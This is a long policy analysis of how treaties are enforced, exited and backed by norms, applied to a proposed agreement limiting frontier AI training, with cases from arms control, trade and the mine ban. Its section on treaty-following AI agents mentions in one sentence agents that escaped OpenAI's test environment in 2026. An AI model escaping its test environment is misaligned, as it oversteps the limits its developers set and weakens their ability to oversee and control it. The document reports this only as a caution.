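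The later treaties are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, and the START treaty that followed cut the warheads it covered by 40%. Neither had any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts only look deep because they are being compared with a Soviet political system that no longer existed. That is a reasonable explanation for START, signed in 1991 a few months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but a weaker one for a treaty signed four years earlier. States have at least occasionally made deep cuts without formal penalties when their leaders wanted the cuts badly enough.

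The enforcement school's best evidence came from trade. The negotiators who created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the 1990s removed many serious trade barriers and made violations much easier to punish. During European integration, member states likewise gave their court more power over states that broke the rules as they took on deeper commitments.

Both schools cite the case of oil tankers as support. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but compliance was almost perfect.

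Managerialists credit transparency, since inspectors can check a ship's tanks in port but can't watch the ship in mid-ocean. The enforcement school points out that authorities could bar a ship without the right certificate from port or detain it, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. Both explanations are probably right. The new rule regulated equipment that was easy to check instead of an act that was hard to observe, and port officials could apply the penalty without causing a dispute between governments.

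For a more systematic test, Downs and two colleagues examined 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Of these, 35 had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction, fine or similar procedure. The team scored each agreement for depth and enforcement, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Most of the agreements had no penalties, as the managerialists would expect, but deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement.

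Downs calls the measure of depth "admittedly crude". The team measured how far behaviour had changed since states signed each agreement, and part of that change could have come from cheaper technology, which Downs considers a major cause of cooperation. The correlation also can't show whether penalties made states change or whether states that already intended to change were more willing to accept penalties. It does show that governments negotiating demanding agreements have tended to want enforcement, which counts against the view that enforcement is irrelevant.

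Downs also questions whether the rarity of punishment between states shows that enforcement matters little. If a threat works, nobody has to carry it out. Two governments may settle a dispute quietly because both know what a formal case would bring, much as defendants accept plea bargains because they know they could face a trial.

Some scholars make a stronger objection, that penalties scare states away and so stop an agreement from growing. They would start with soft commitments and nearly universal membership, and let discussion gradually change what governments want. Downs compared 14 environmental agreements built this way with seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical agreement in the smaller group was 53% deeper, and membership in that group grew by an average of 308%. Nearly a third of the soft agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. Seven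 agreements is a small sample, and a treaty that starts with five members grows by 300% if it reaches twenty. But the comparison gives some support for starting an AI treaty with a small club that accepts real penalties.

### The evidence from 224 studies

Much later, public health researchers made the broadest attempt to measure what treaties achieve. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) applied medicine's methods for combining clinical studies. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. They pooled the 82 studies that were good enough and reported their results in enough detail.

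Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards, although that doesn't establish that the treaty caused it.

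The researchers then compared four kinds of provision:

- transparency mechanisms, through which parties share information;
- oversight mechanisms, which monitor what parties do;
- complaint mechanisms, which settle grievances;
- enforcement mechanisms, which penalise a party for not complying.

In fields other than trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty feature that researchers linked to better results. Two of them, Poirier and Hoffman, conclude in a summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that future treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. By that standard, the Council of Europe's AI convention looks unpromising.

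This seems to be a clear win for the enforcement school, since transparency and oversight are what managerialists recommend. But the finding rests on very few treaties. The pooled analysis covered 53, and Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how many of them had enforcement mechanisms:

| Subject of the treaties | Treaties analysed | With enforcement mechanisms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
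| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance, only two had enforcement mechanisms, and both were environmental. The study therefore has no direct evidence of how penalties affect security treaties, the kind that an agreement on transformative AI would most resemble. Poirier and Hoffman may be right to suggest that enforcement could make security treaties more effective, but they are extrapolating from two environmental agreements.

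In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier says that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms. This is weaker evidence against the theory that deep cooperation needs penalties than it appears, because a country that suffers from a neighbour's illegal tariff can raise its own. The enforcement school counts this retaliation as enforcement even if the treaty never mentions it, but a study that codes the text of treaties would not record it.

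The scale is also a problem, because a high score can mean a large effect or just plentiful data. To compare torture with tariffs, the researchers converted every result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose one treaty reduced torture by 20%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points, and another raised trade by 2%, with a standard error of half a point. The first would score about 1.3 and the second 4, although the second effect is a tenth of the size. Economists have far better records of trade than anyone has of torture. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may have shown no effect because nobody has studied them rigorously enough.

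*Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, a separate analysis of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, supports the positive result for trade. It found that the WTO and its predecessor increased trade on average, though the individual estimates varied widely and some were negative. The team had planned the comparison of enforcement mechanisms beforehand in a protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

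Nearly all of this evidence is observational. It compares states that chose to join a treaty with states that didn't, so it is hard to separate the treaty's effect from the states' reasons for joining. A repressive government might sign a human rights treaty to win diplomatic credit just as it was becoming more repressive, which would make the treaty look harmful. Likewise, governments that accept penalties may have already intended to comply, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

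Studies that measured change from when a treaty was signed found the largest effects. According to Hoffman, studies of ratification found much smaller ones, and studies of entry into force found none. Legal penalties generally can't apply until a treaty is in force, so they are unlikely to explain the early effects. Those may come more from norms, or from states signing when they were about to change anyway.

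Overall, the research moderately supports the claim that demanding agreements need some negative consequence for violators, though not necessarily one written into the treaty. It gives much less support to any particular list of sanctions, and almost none of it concerns powerful states that believe their security is at stake.

### Punishing powerful states

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party commits a serious enough breach, the others may suspend or end the treaty. This threat can deter only a state that values the treaty. Simone argues in *Strong States' Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest* that the penalties for breaking treaties are minimal, especially for strong states.

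The UN Security Council can order sanctions or force, and it acted against Iraq in the 1990s and later against North Korea. But *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*, a course text on arms control, notes that the vetoes of the five permanent members have often hampered the Council. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI treaty, are both permanent members, so a treaty that relied on the Council could penalise almost any other country but not them.

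Trade law shows how far states can get with a stronger system, and how such a system can fail. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling, including the loser. Members used authorised sanctions once in nearly half a century. The United States often bypassed the system. Between 1974 and 1994, it imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it brought.

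Other governments disliked this pressure, and it helped persuade them to accept a better system. When the WTO began work in 1995, a single state could no longer veto a ruling. Members had to adopt it unless all of them, including the winner, agreed to reject it. A state could appeal to a standing Appellate Body, whose decision was final. If the loser neither changed its policy nor offered compensation, the winner got permission to retaliate. In 1996, Downs and colleagues described this as one of the clearest signs that deeper cooperation requires stronger enforcement.

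The WTO's dispute system still depended on member states to appoint its judges. The United States, which had done much to create the system, came to believe that the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments. By December 2019 the body had too few members to hear appeals. A state that lost a case could then stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because no one could hear the appeal. The EU, China and others agreed on a substitute appeals process for disputes among themselves, but the United States did not join.

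The WTO's rules remained legally binding throughout, as Alexovičová (2024) notes in *Enforcement of Multilateral Trade Regulation by Non-State Actors*, but there was no longer a working system for applying them. The United States brought this about by withholding its consent to a few appointments, without having to defy a ruling. The designers of an AI inspectorate or tribunal would have to ask which members could do the same by refusing to approve a director, a budget or a list of inspectors.

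Governments may also want penalties to be weak. Downs suggests that the old trade agreement's penalties were deliberately weak. Politicians generally favoured free trade but knew they might have to protect some industry in a bad recession, so they chose penalties strong enough to discourage routine cheating but mild enough to accept in an emergency. AI negotiators could be tempted to do the same. Rival governments, each worried that the other would make a breakthrough, might insist on penalties mild enough that they could still break the rules if they felt they had to. But although states can tolerate an occasional trade breach under pressure, no penalty could compensate them for another state's secret attempt at superintelligence.

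### Responding to a violation of an AI treaty

The MIRI draft treaty provides for responses ranging from sanctions to military action. This range is sensible, partly because a milder threat can deter better than a severe one if it is more believable. Suppose a government would gain 1 by cheating and lose 20 in a military strike. If it thinks there is only a 4% chance that its rival would attack, its expected loss is 0.8, so it cheats. Being cut off from advanced chips would be a loss of only 3, but if the government thinks there is a 50% chance of that, its expected loss is 1.5, so it complies.

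The lower steps also allow for the managerialists' approach. If a company in a small member state went slightly over the limit because its engineers miscounted, the useful responses would be a correction and perhaps technical help. Treating the case as a hostile act would make other governments less willing to report their own mistakes.

A violation by the United States or China is harder to punish, because either could veto a collective penalty in the draft's Executive Council. The other power would have to respond alone. Its simplest option is to restart its own development, but a renewed race would endanger it along with everyone else, which is why the threat to restart sometimes failed in Gan's model. Penalties that don't involve building more powerful AI, such as cutting off chips, trade or finance, avoid that problem, though they are weaker against a country that makes its own chips.

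Force is the most severe form of enforcement, and it has been used against a suspected weapons programme before. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor because it trusted neither Iraq's declarations nor the international inspections. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* judges that Israel's doubts were well founded but that the attack's legality was questionable. The raid destroyed the reactor, but ten years later Iraq still had a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq could not retaliate on a large scale, whereas an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, would be an attack by one nuclear power on another. Chayes and Chayes worried that retaliation over minor breaches of trade and environmental rules could lead to a long series of further retaliation. Between nuclear powers, even the first exchange could be disastrous.

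A monitor may mistake a large climate simulation for a forbidden training run, and the accused state, knowing it is innocent, may treat the penalty as aggression and retaliate. If monitors had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one during a 36-month pause would be 84%, so a treaty that collapsed at the first alarm would probably not last.

Downs recommends requiring stronger evidence before punishing a state, and punishing more heavily once that evidence exists. If penalties in the example required alarms in two consecutive months, the chance of a wrongful penalty would fall to about 8%. But waiting for the second alarm takes a month, and the response window may be only a few months long. The incident channel that the United States announced in September 2026 might shorten the wait. Downs also expects politicians to find such rules difficult, since opponents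 can accuse them of ignoring violations.

Some of these difficulties shrink if the penalty falls on companies, as it did with tankers. A treaty could require every large data centre to carry monitoring hardware and a certificate, and let members refuse chips or business to any site without a certificate. Officials could then turn away an uncertified company without threatening a foreign government. This could work well against commercial developers who need customers and suppliers, but it would do little against a secret government facility that already had its chips.

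#### AI agents that refuse to break treaties

Another alternative to punishing violations is to make them harder to commit. Aarne and Petrie's proposed devices would block forbidden uses of a chip. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes designing AI agents, systems that can pursue goals with little supervision, to follow treaties.

States would build their AI agents to follow instructions loyally unless doing so would break a designated treaty. For example, if two countries had agreed not to attack each other's critical infrastructure, one country's agents would refuse an official's order to break into the other's power grid. The same approach could cover limits on automated AI research, or promises by leading states to share the benefits of AI. The constraint would matter more as agents took over more government work.

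The article presents AI agents that keep to treaties as a partial answer to several obstacles facing AI agreements. Governments resist intrusive monitoring of how they use their AI systems, they may doubt that a rival will keep its promises, and agents without legal constraints might find and exploit loopholes in a treaty. If the agents themselves kept to the treaty, the parties would have less need to monitor each other's every action or threaten penalties for violations.

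An AI agent would also have to interpret the treaty. It could apply the Vienna Convention's general rules of interpretation, or the parties could write special rules and create a body to settle doubtful cases. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes holding states legally responsible for what their agents do, under an updated reading of existing law, without giving the agents legal personality. Precise clauses would suit this arrangement much better than vague ones, which rival states' agents might read differently.

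According to the article, the mechanism would be powerful and verifiable only if it proves technically and legally feasible. The article also acknowledges that current agents have trouble staying coherent over long tasks and reliable in complex environments. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in 2026 showed that developers can't yet count on an agent to stay within its limits.

Even an agent that always followed the treaty would bind only the government that used it. A state that wanted to cheat could give the forbidden task to an ordinary agent, or to people. Its rivals would therefore need to know that it had no other capable agents at work, so they would still have to search for undeclared chips and secret data centres. They would also have to inspect the treaty-following agents closely enough to trust them, and a government might be reluctant to open up systems that it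 used for military planning or intelligence. The article covers only agents that states deploy, though it acknowledges that the question of private companies' agents is critical.

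## Withdrawal and declining compliance

A government that finds a treaty too burdensome can usually leave without risking a penalty for breaking it, provided it follows the treaty's rules for withdrawal. It can also wait for the treaty to expire and decline to renew it. If it stays, it may break the rules openly or comply a little less each year, sending reports late and leaving dues unpaid.

When compliance declines quietly, other members find it hard to respond because no single lapse seems worth a dispute. The parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change were due to submit new reports on their emission targets in February 2025. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that only 57 of the 194 had done so by September. In 2017, members of a UN convention on conventional weapons had to cancel what would have been their first formal expert meeting on autonomous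 weapons because several had not paid their contributions.

A state that openly breaches a treaty keeps its seat, its vote and its access to the treaty's meetings, while a state that withdraws gives these up. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) criticizes scholars for often treating breach and withdrawal alike as "defection", although a state that withdraws announces its exit and so lets the others prepare.

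### The law of leaving

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties consent. It normally has to leave the whole treaty, so a government that objected only to inspections could not drop those and keep the rest. A state that tries to leave without meeting the treaty's conditions remains a party, and may be in breach if it stops complying. Even a valid exit doesn't excuse violations the state committed while it was a member.

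If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention presumes that states may not leave it unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that leaves on either ground must give twelve months' notice. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes this rule as an uneasy compromise. Humphrey Waldock, a British lawyer who worked on the draft for the United Nations, had proposed listing the kinds of treaty that states could leave, such as alliances and trade agreements, and those they could not, such as peace and disarmament treaties. The drafters could not agree on the lists.

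North Korea tested the presumption against withdrawal in 1997, when it tried to leave a human rights covenant that had no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee and the UN Secretary-General both rejected the attempt. An AI treaty without an exit clause would invite a similar dispute, since governments could disagree about whether it was a disarmament treaty or a technical cooperation agreement.

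A state can also try to leave because circumstances have fundamentally changed, but the Vienna Convention makes this difficult. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. Finke thinks an AI treaty might meet this test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But anyone negotiating such a treaty would worry about that, so a government could hardly claim later that nobody had foreseen it. The negotiators would do better to name this danger in the exit clause.

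Exit clauses vary a good deal:

| Treaty | Notice | Reasons required | Special terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | None | One state's notice ended the treaty for all |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | Notice also goes to the UN Security Council |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Extraordinary events | None |
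| Mine ban convention (1997) | 6 months | Full explanation | No effect while the state is in an armed conflict |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 12 months | None | No notice in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Extraordinary events | No effect while the state is in an armed conflict |

A state may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it thinks extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It judges for itself whether events meet that standard, so in practice it only has to describe them and give three months' notice.

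A state can leave the mine ban convention for any reason by giving six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice period ends, it must keep to the ban until the war is over. This prevents states from leaving just when their armies most want mines. It also gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave before it starts.

### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left a treaty about once every ten days. These withdrawals were concentrated in a small share of treaties. Of the 5,416 treaties that states concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5%) had lost a member. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14% of those concluded in the first five years after the Second World War.

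Helfer's count includes many routine withdrawals. For example, when a state ratifies the new version of an international labour convention, it may automatically leave the old one. But Helfer could not count threats to leave, which governments sometimes use to win concessions without leaving.

Helfer argues that exit clauses help states agree to join treaties, even if nobody uses them. Suppose a government sees an 80% chance that it will gain 3 units from a treaty and a 20% chance that it will lose 15. On average it would lose 0.6 by joining, so it stays out. If an exit clause let it leave after losing only 4, it would gain 1.6 on average by joining. Governments may accept deeper commitments for the same reason.

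But easy exit makes a treaty less reliable once it is in force. Members may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and those who would rather cooperate have less reason to invest in a treaty others may soon abandon. Negotiators therefore want exit terms that discourage leaving. In the example, they could make the terms harsher until the government expected to lose 12 before it got out, at which point it would gain nothing by joining. Overly harsh terms can also lead states to stay in and cheat.

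Withdrawing from a treaty seems to do modest harm to a state's diplomatic relations. Averell Schmidt, using a dataset of all treaties registered with the United Nations, found that after a state withdrew, the other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. That might deter a government that was merely annoyed with a treaty, but probably not one that feared for its survival.

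*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a dissertation on treaty withdrawal, found that precise rules and delegation to outside bodies made members more likely to leave, while procedures for settling disputes may have made them less likely to. The increase may only reflect the heavier obligations that such treaties impose. But an effective AI treaty would probably need both precise limits and a body to apply them, so the finding suggests that its drafters should expect at least one member to want to leave.

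### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It objected to joint American and South Korean military exercises and to the IAEA's demand to inspect two undeclared sites. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before the three-month notice period ended.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea revived its 1993 notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, blaming hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. It argued that it could leave the next day because it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. Many parties have never accepted this, and the United States regards North Korea as in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

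No other state has left the treaty. South Korea and Japan had the strongest reasons to follow and the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but American military protection and their dependence on trade probably held them back more than the treaty's wording did. For most other members, a North Korean bomb did little to change their safety, and the sanctions that followed made leaving look unattractive.

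### Russia's neighbours and the mine ban

The mine ban convention had never lost a member before 2025. On 18 March that year, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. They said in the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025) that security in the region had fundamentally deteriorated and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Two weeks later, Finland also decided to leave, according to the Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic states and Poland withdraw from Ottawa treaty on anti-personnel mines*.

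Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) records that the three Baltic states gave formal notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five had left by the end of February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The remaining parties expressed "regret". New Zealand, speaking for a group that included Brazil and Mexico, thought this too weak.

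The five governments that withdrew within a few months of each other were all reacting to the same war, so the clustering alone does not show that one exit led to the next. FOI's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study of the Finnish decision by Sweden's defence research agency, attributes it above all to a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics after the invasion of Ukraine. Politics in Finland and the United States also contributed, as did Finland's demography and economy. The neighbours' example may have affected the timing, because Finland did not have to go first and four countries that leave together share the criticism.

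The exits haven't spread beyond the region, and Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in. Lebanon joined during a conflict of its own, and membership stood at 162 in November 2026, down from 166 before the exits, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's exit did little to change the case for giving up mines for countries without a threatening neighbour.

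A clause in the convention prevented Ukraine from leaving while it was at war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead, and in December the other parties replied that the convention does not allow suspension. Ukraine remains a party but has not complied. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey, reports that it has been using and producing mines, including 3D-printed ones and ones that it drops from drones.

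The departures from the mine ban treaty may be hard to reverse, because once factories and export orders exist, some people will have a commercial reason to oppose rejoining. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines. Finland, which destroyed its stockpile after joining the treaty in 2012, wants a million for about €100 million. Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million* quotes an army colonel who sees possible customers in Poland and the Baltic states.

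Finland's president launched the Call for Control of frontier AI in the same year that his country left the mine ban. Zaghloul (2026) discusses this contrast in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*. The two policies could be consistent. Finland left the ban when Russia, which had never accepted it, came to look more dangerous. A government could likewise sincerely support limits on AI and still abandon them if a rival outside the treaty came to look more threatening.

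### The end of New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to deliver them, and provided for inspections. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, without either side having to give notice or a reason.

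Russia had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, the United States was not interested because it did not want to limit its arsenal while China's was growing, and it would accept a new agreement only if China joined. China has long replied that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first. It has more than 600 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*).

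Very little has replaced New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Two days after it expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal between the two countries to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant, however, describes them as having no limits on their arsenals, not even tacit ones. If the deal existed, it ran out in August 2026. Some older agreements on avoiding accidental war remain in force.

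On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), although Xi's own statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first. A new treaty would take time even with goodwill. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, quotes the Kremlin's spokesman as expecting "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations".

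The United States and Russia were the treaty's only members, so no third country could follow them out. But the dispute shows how states become less willing to accept limits when others are free of them. The United States points to China, and Russia says it can't ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. France announced plans in March to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size, though it had its own reasons, including fear of Russia.

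Arms control has a clearer example of one exit causing another. On 13 June 2002, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against nuclear missiles. The next day, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement on missiles with multiple warheads. Russian legislators had linked the two treaties when they ratified START II, because limits on their missiles looked riskier if the United States could defend against the rest.

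### How a few departures can become many

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter used a simple model to explain why one crowd riots and a very similar crowd does not. The model applies to treaties if each member complies only while enough others do.

Suppose ten states belong to a treaty and one leaves because its government has changed. The other nine differ in how many departures it would take to make them leave too:

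| | Departures needed to make each of the other nine leave | Result of the first departure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | All ten leave |
| Treaty B | 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Two leave and eight stay |

In treaty A, the first departure causes a second, the second causes a third, and so on until every state has left. Treaty B differs only in that one state will leave after three others have left, rather than two. The first departure still causes a second, but no state will leave after just two, so the withdrawals stop. Someone who interviewed all the governments beforehand would have found the two groups almost equally committed.

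Treaty B is not safe, though, because if any third member then leaves for its own reasons, the rest follow. Diplomats might therefore achieve more by reassuring the one or two least committed members than by strengthening the resolve of states that were never likely to leave.

Governments also have to guess whether others are complying. If most members send their reports late, a punctual government may conclude that hardly anyone still takes the treaty seriously, even if most are otherwise complying. Small lapses can therefore lead one government after another to comply less, even if none formally withdraws. The norm behind the treaty may weaken at the same time.

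Nothing like this has happened to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the mine ban. Most of their members apparently either tolerate many departures or comply for reasons that don't depend on other members. Real states also care about who leaves. Fifty small countries could quit an AI treaty without much effect, but if either the United States or China left, the other would probably leave too.

### Leaving an AI treaty

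In a paper published in July 2026, Finke considers how an agreement to limit frontier AI should end. Finke assumes that the agreement caps the computation in any training run, as the MIRI draft does, and that China and the members of NATO have signed it but some less capable states have not. Finke also assumes that the parties can't switch off each other's data centres, so they comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations.

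Finke reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified how the parties would know that the treaty as a whole had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before then. An AI treaty would also need terms for what happens once it succeeds, because a permanent ceiling on AI would forgo the benefits of more capable systems even after researchers had learned to build them safely.

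The paper compares several conditions for raising the ceiling by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states, and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify but is no evidence of safety. A period without AI accidents is also easy to verify, but accidents with weaker models reveal little about stronger ones, and someone who wanted to prolong the treaty could cause accidents on purpose. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough.

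Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any party could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty gets enough chips to train a model at the treaty's ceiling and starts building a data centre for them. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began could resume their own development in time to stay ahead. Finke notes that 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer notice.

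#### Why a notice period from arms control may not fit

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's three months' notice of withdrawal works partly because a country with no weapons programme needs years to build a bomb, so its rivals get far more warning than the treaty requires. Landmines also take time to produce after a country withdraws. Finland left the mine ban treaty in January 2026 and does not expect to produce mines until 2028.

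A state that leaves an AI treaty may already have the chips, engineers and code, so the notice period could be most of the warning that anyone gets. Finke's four-month notice period protects a member against an outsider but does much less for the members that stay. If the United States gave notice, China would have four months to prepare for a race against a country that Finke estimates is about seven months ahead. China would probably give notice the same day. The United States could also use the four months to build data centres and start training in them as soon as its obligations ended.

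A long notice period, by contrast, might lead a government to break the treaty rather than wait to withdraw. A government that believed a rival outside the treaty would overtake it in six months, for example, would be unlikely to wait twelve. AI can also change considerably over a year, since the computation needed for a given level of ability has historically fallen by about two-thirds per year.

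If there were no capable outsiders, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But any member could end that treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. Leaving the clause out would also lose the advantage Helfer describes, since governments unsure about AI would find it harder to sign.

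#### Ways to make exit safer

One option is to set a long notice period, perhaps a year, and shorten it only if inspectors confirm a specific danger, such as a country outside the treaty training above the ceiling. This would protect the remaining members in ordinary cases while still letting members leave quickly in the emergency Finke has in mind. The parties would have to agree beforehand on what counts as confirmation.

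The treaty could also release a departing state from its duties in stages. For example, the state might have to keep to the training ceiling for four months, then could train at up to twice that level, and after eight months at up to ten times the ceiling. It would still have to admit inspectors until the end of the year. Other states could see how fast it was scaling up and match it, which might keep them from assuming the worst and abandoning all restraint at once. A state that wanted to leave quickly would still be tempted to skip the stages, much as North Korea claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

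Regular review dates give unhappy members a chance to change the terms before they decide to leave. If a review ends without agreement, it matters a great deal whether the treaty lapses or continues. Under Finke's plan, the treaty seems to lapse after five years unless the parties act, so a single major power could end it by refusing to extend it. New START ended in much the same way. If the treaty instead continued until the parties agreed to relax it, that power would have to withdraw openly and explain itself, but it might be less willing to join.

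A known end date can also weaken compliance before it arrives, since cheating near the end leaves other members little time to retaliate. Finke expects developers who think the agreement won't be renewed to spend its last months preparing to race. Deciding on renewal a year or more before the end date would weaken this incentive, because a member that started preparing early could still lose the extension.

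Some obligations could continue after a state leaves. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear technology to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer abandoned its safeguards. Sellers of AI chips could ask for similar terms, or require monitoring to continue for as long as the chips were in use. This would make it less attractive to join a treaty, stock up on hardware and leave. Such terms would be much easier to impose on a small importer than on the United States or China, and no clause could recover what a country's researchers had learned while it was a member.

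## How norms gain authority

Nearly all members of the mine ban convention have stayed in it, although it imposes no sanctions on states that leave. Many never had much use for mines, but Norway, which borders Russia, has stayed too. Some governments seem to keep to the ban partly because they think states like them should.

### Advocates, followers and habit

Most research on how norms gain authority builds on or disputes the model in Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). In this model, a successful norm goes through three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. Different people are mainly responsible for each stage.

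Norms emerge because people campaign for them. Finnemore and Sikkink call these people norm entrepreneurs. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. Commanders at the time treated captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that they could protect the wounded and still win. Campaigners for women's suffrage also faced an established view of women's role, and some broke windows or went on hunger strike to challenge it. Norm entrepreneurs often have little to gain personally, so Finnemore and Sikkink explain their efforts mainly by empathy, altruism and conviction.

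This stage can be very slow. The American campaign for women's suffrage began at Seneca Falls in 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. None of them did so without strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations.

Over the next twenty years, about 48 more countries followed, including some with little or no domestic campaign. In this stage, the cascade, governments that have already adopted a norm press others to join them, as do international organisations and campaign groups. They praise governments that adopt the norm and criticise those that don't, and sometimes offer aid or impose sanctions.

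Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that governments give in to this pressure for reasons of legitimacy, conformity and esteem. Citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it, so foreign approval can help it stay in power. Leaders also want to show that their country belongs, and to think well of themselves. Much of the evidence for conformity and esteem comes from experiments on individuals, which Finnemore and Sikkink admit is hard to extend to states. Praise may sometimes work better than criticism. In the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, some governments seem to have joined early because they wanted to be seen as leaders.

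In the last stage, people stop discussing the norm. Few governments now debate whether women should vote or whether armies may shoot medics. Repetition and professional training help produce this habit. Doctors, soldiers and lawyers are taught what people in their profession do and don't do long before they face a hard case. Internalised norms are difficult to study because people who never consider breaking a rule leave few records of deciding to keep it.

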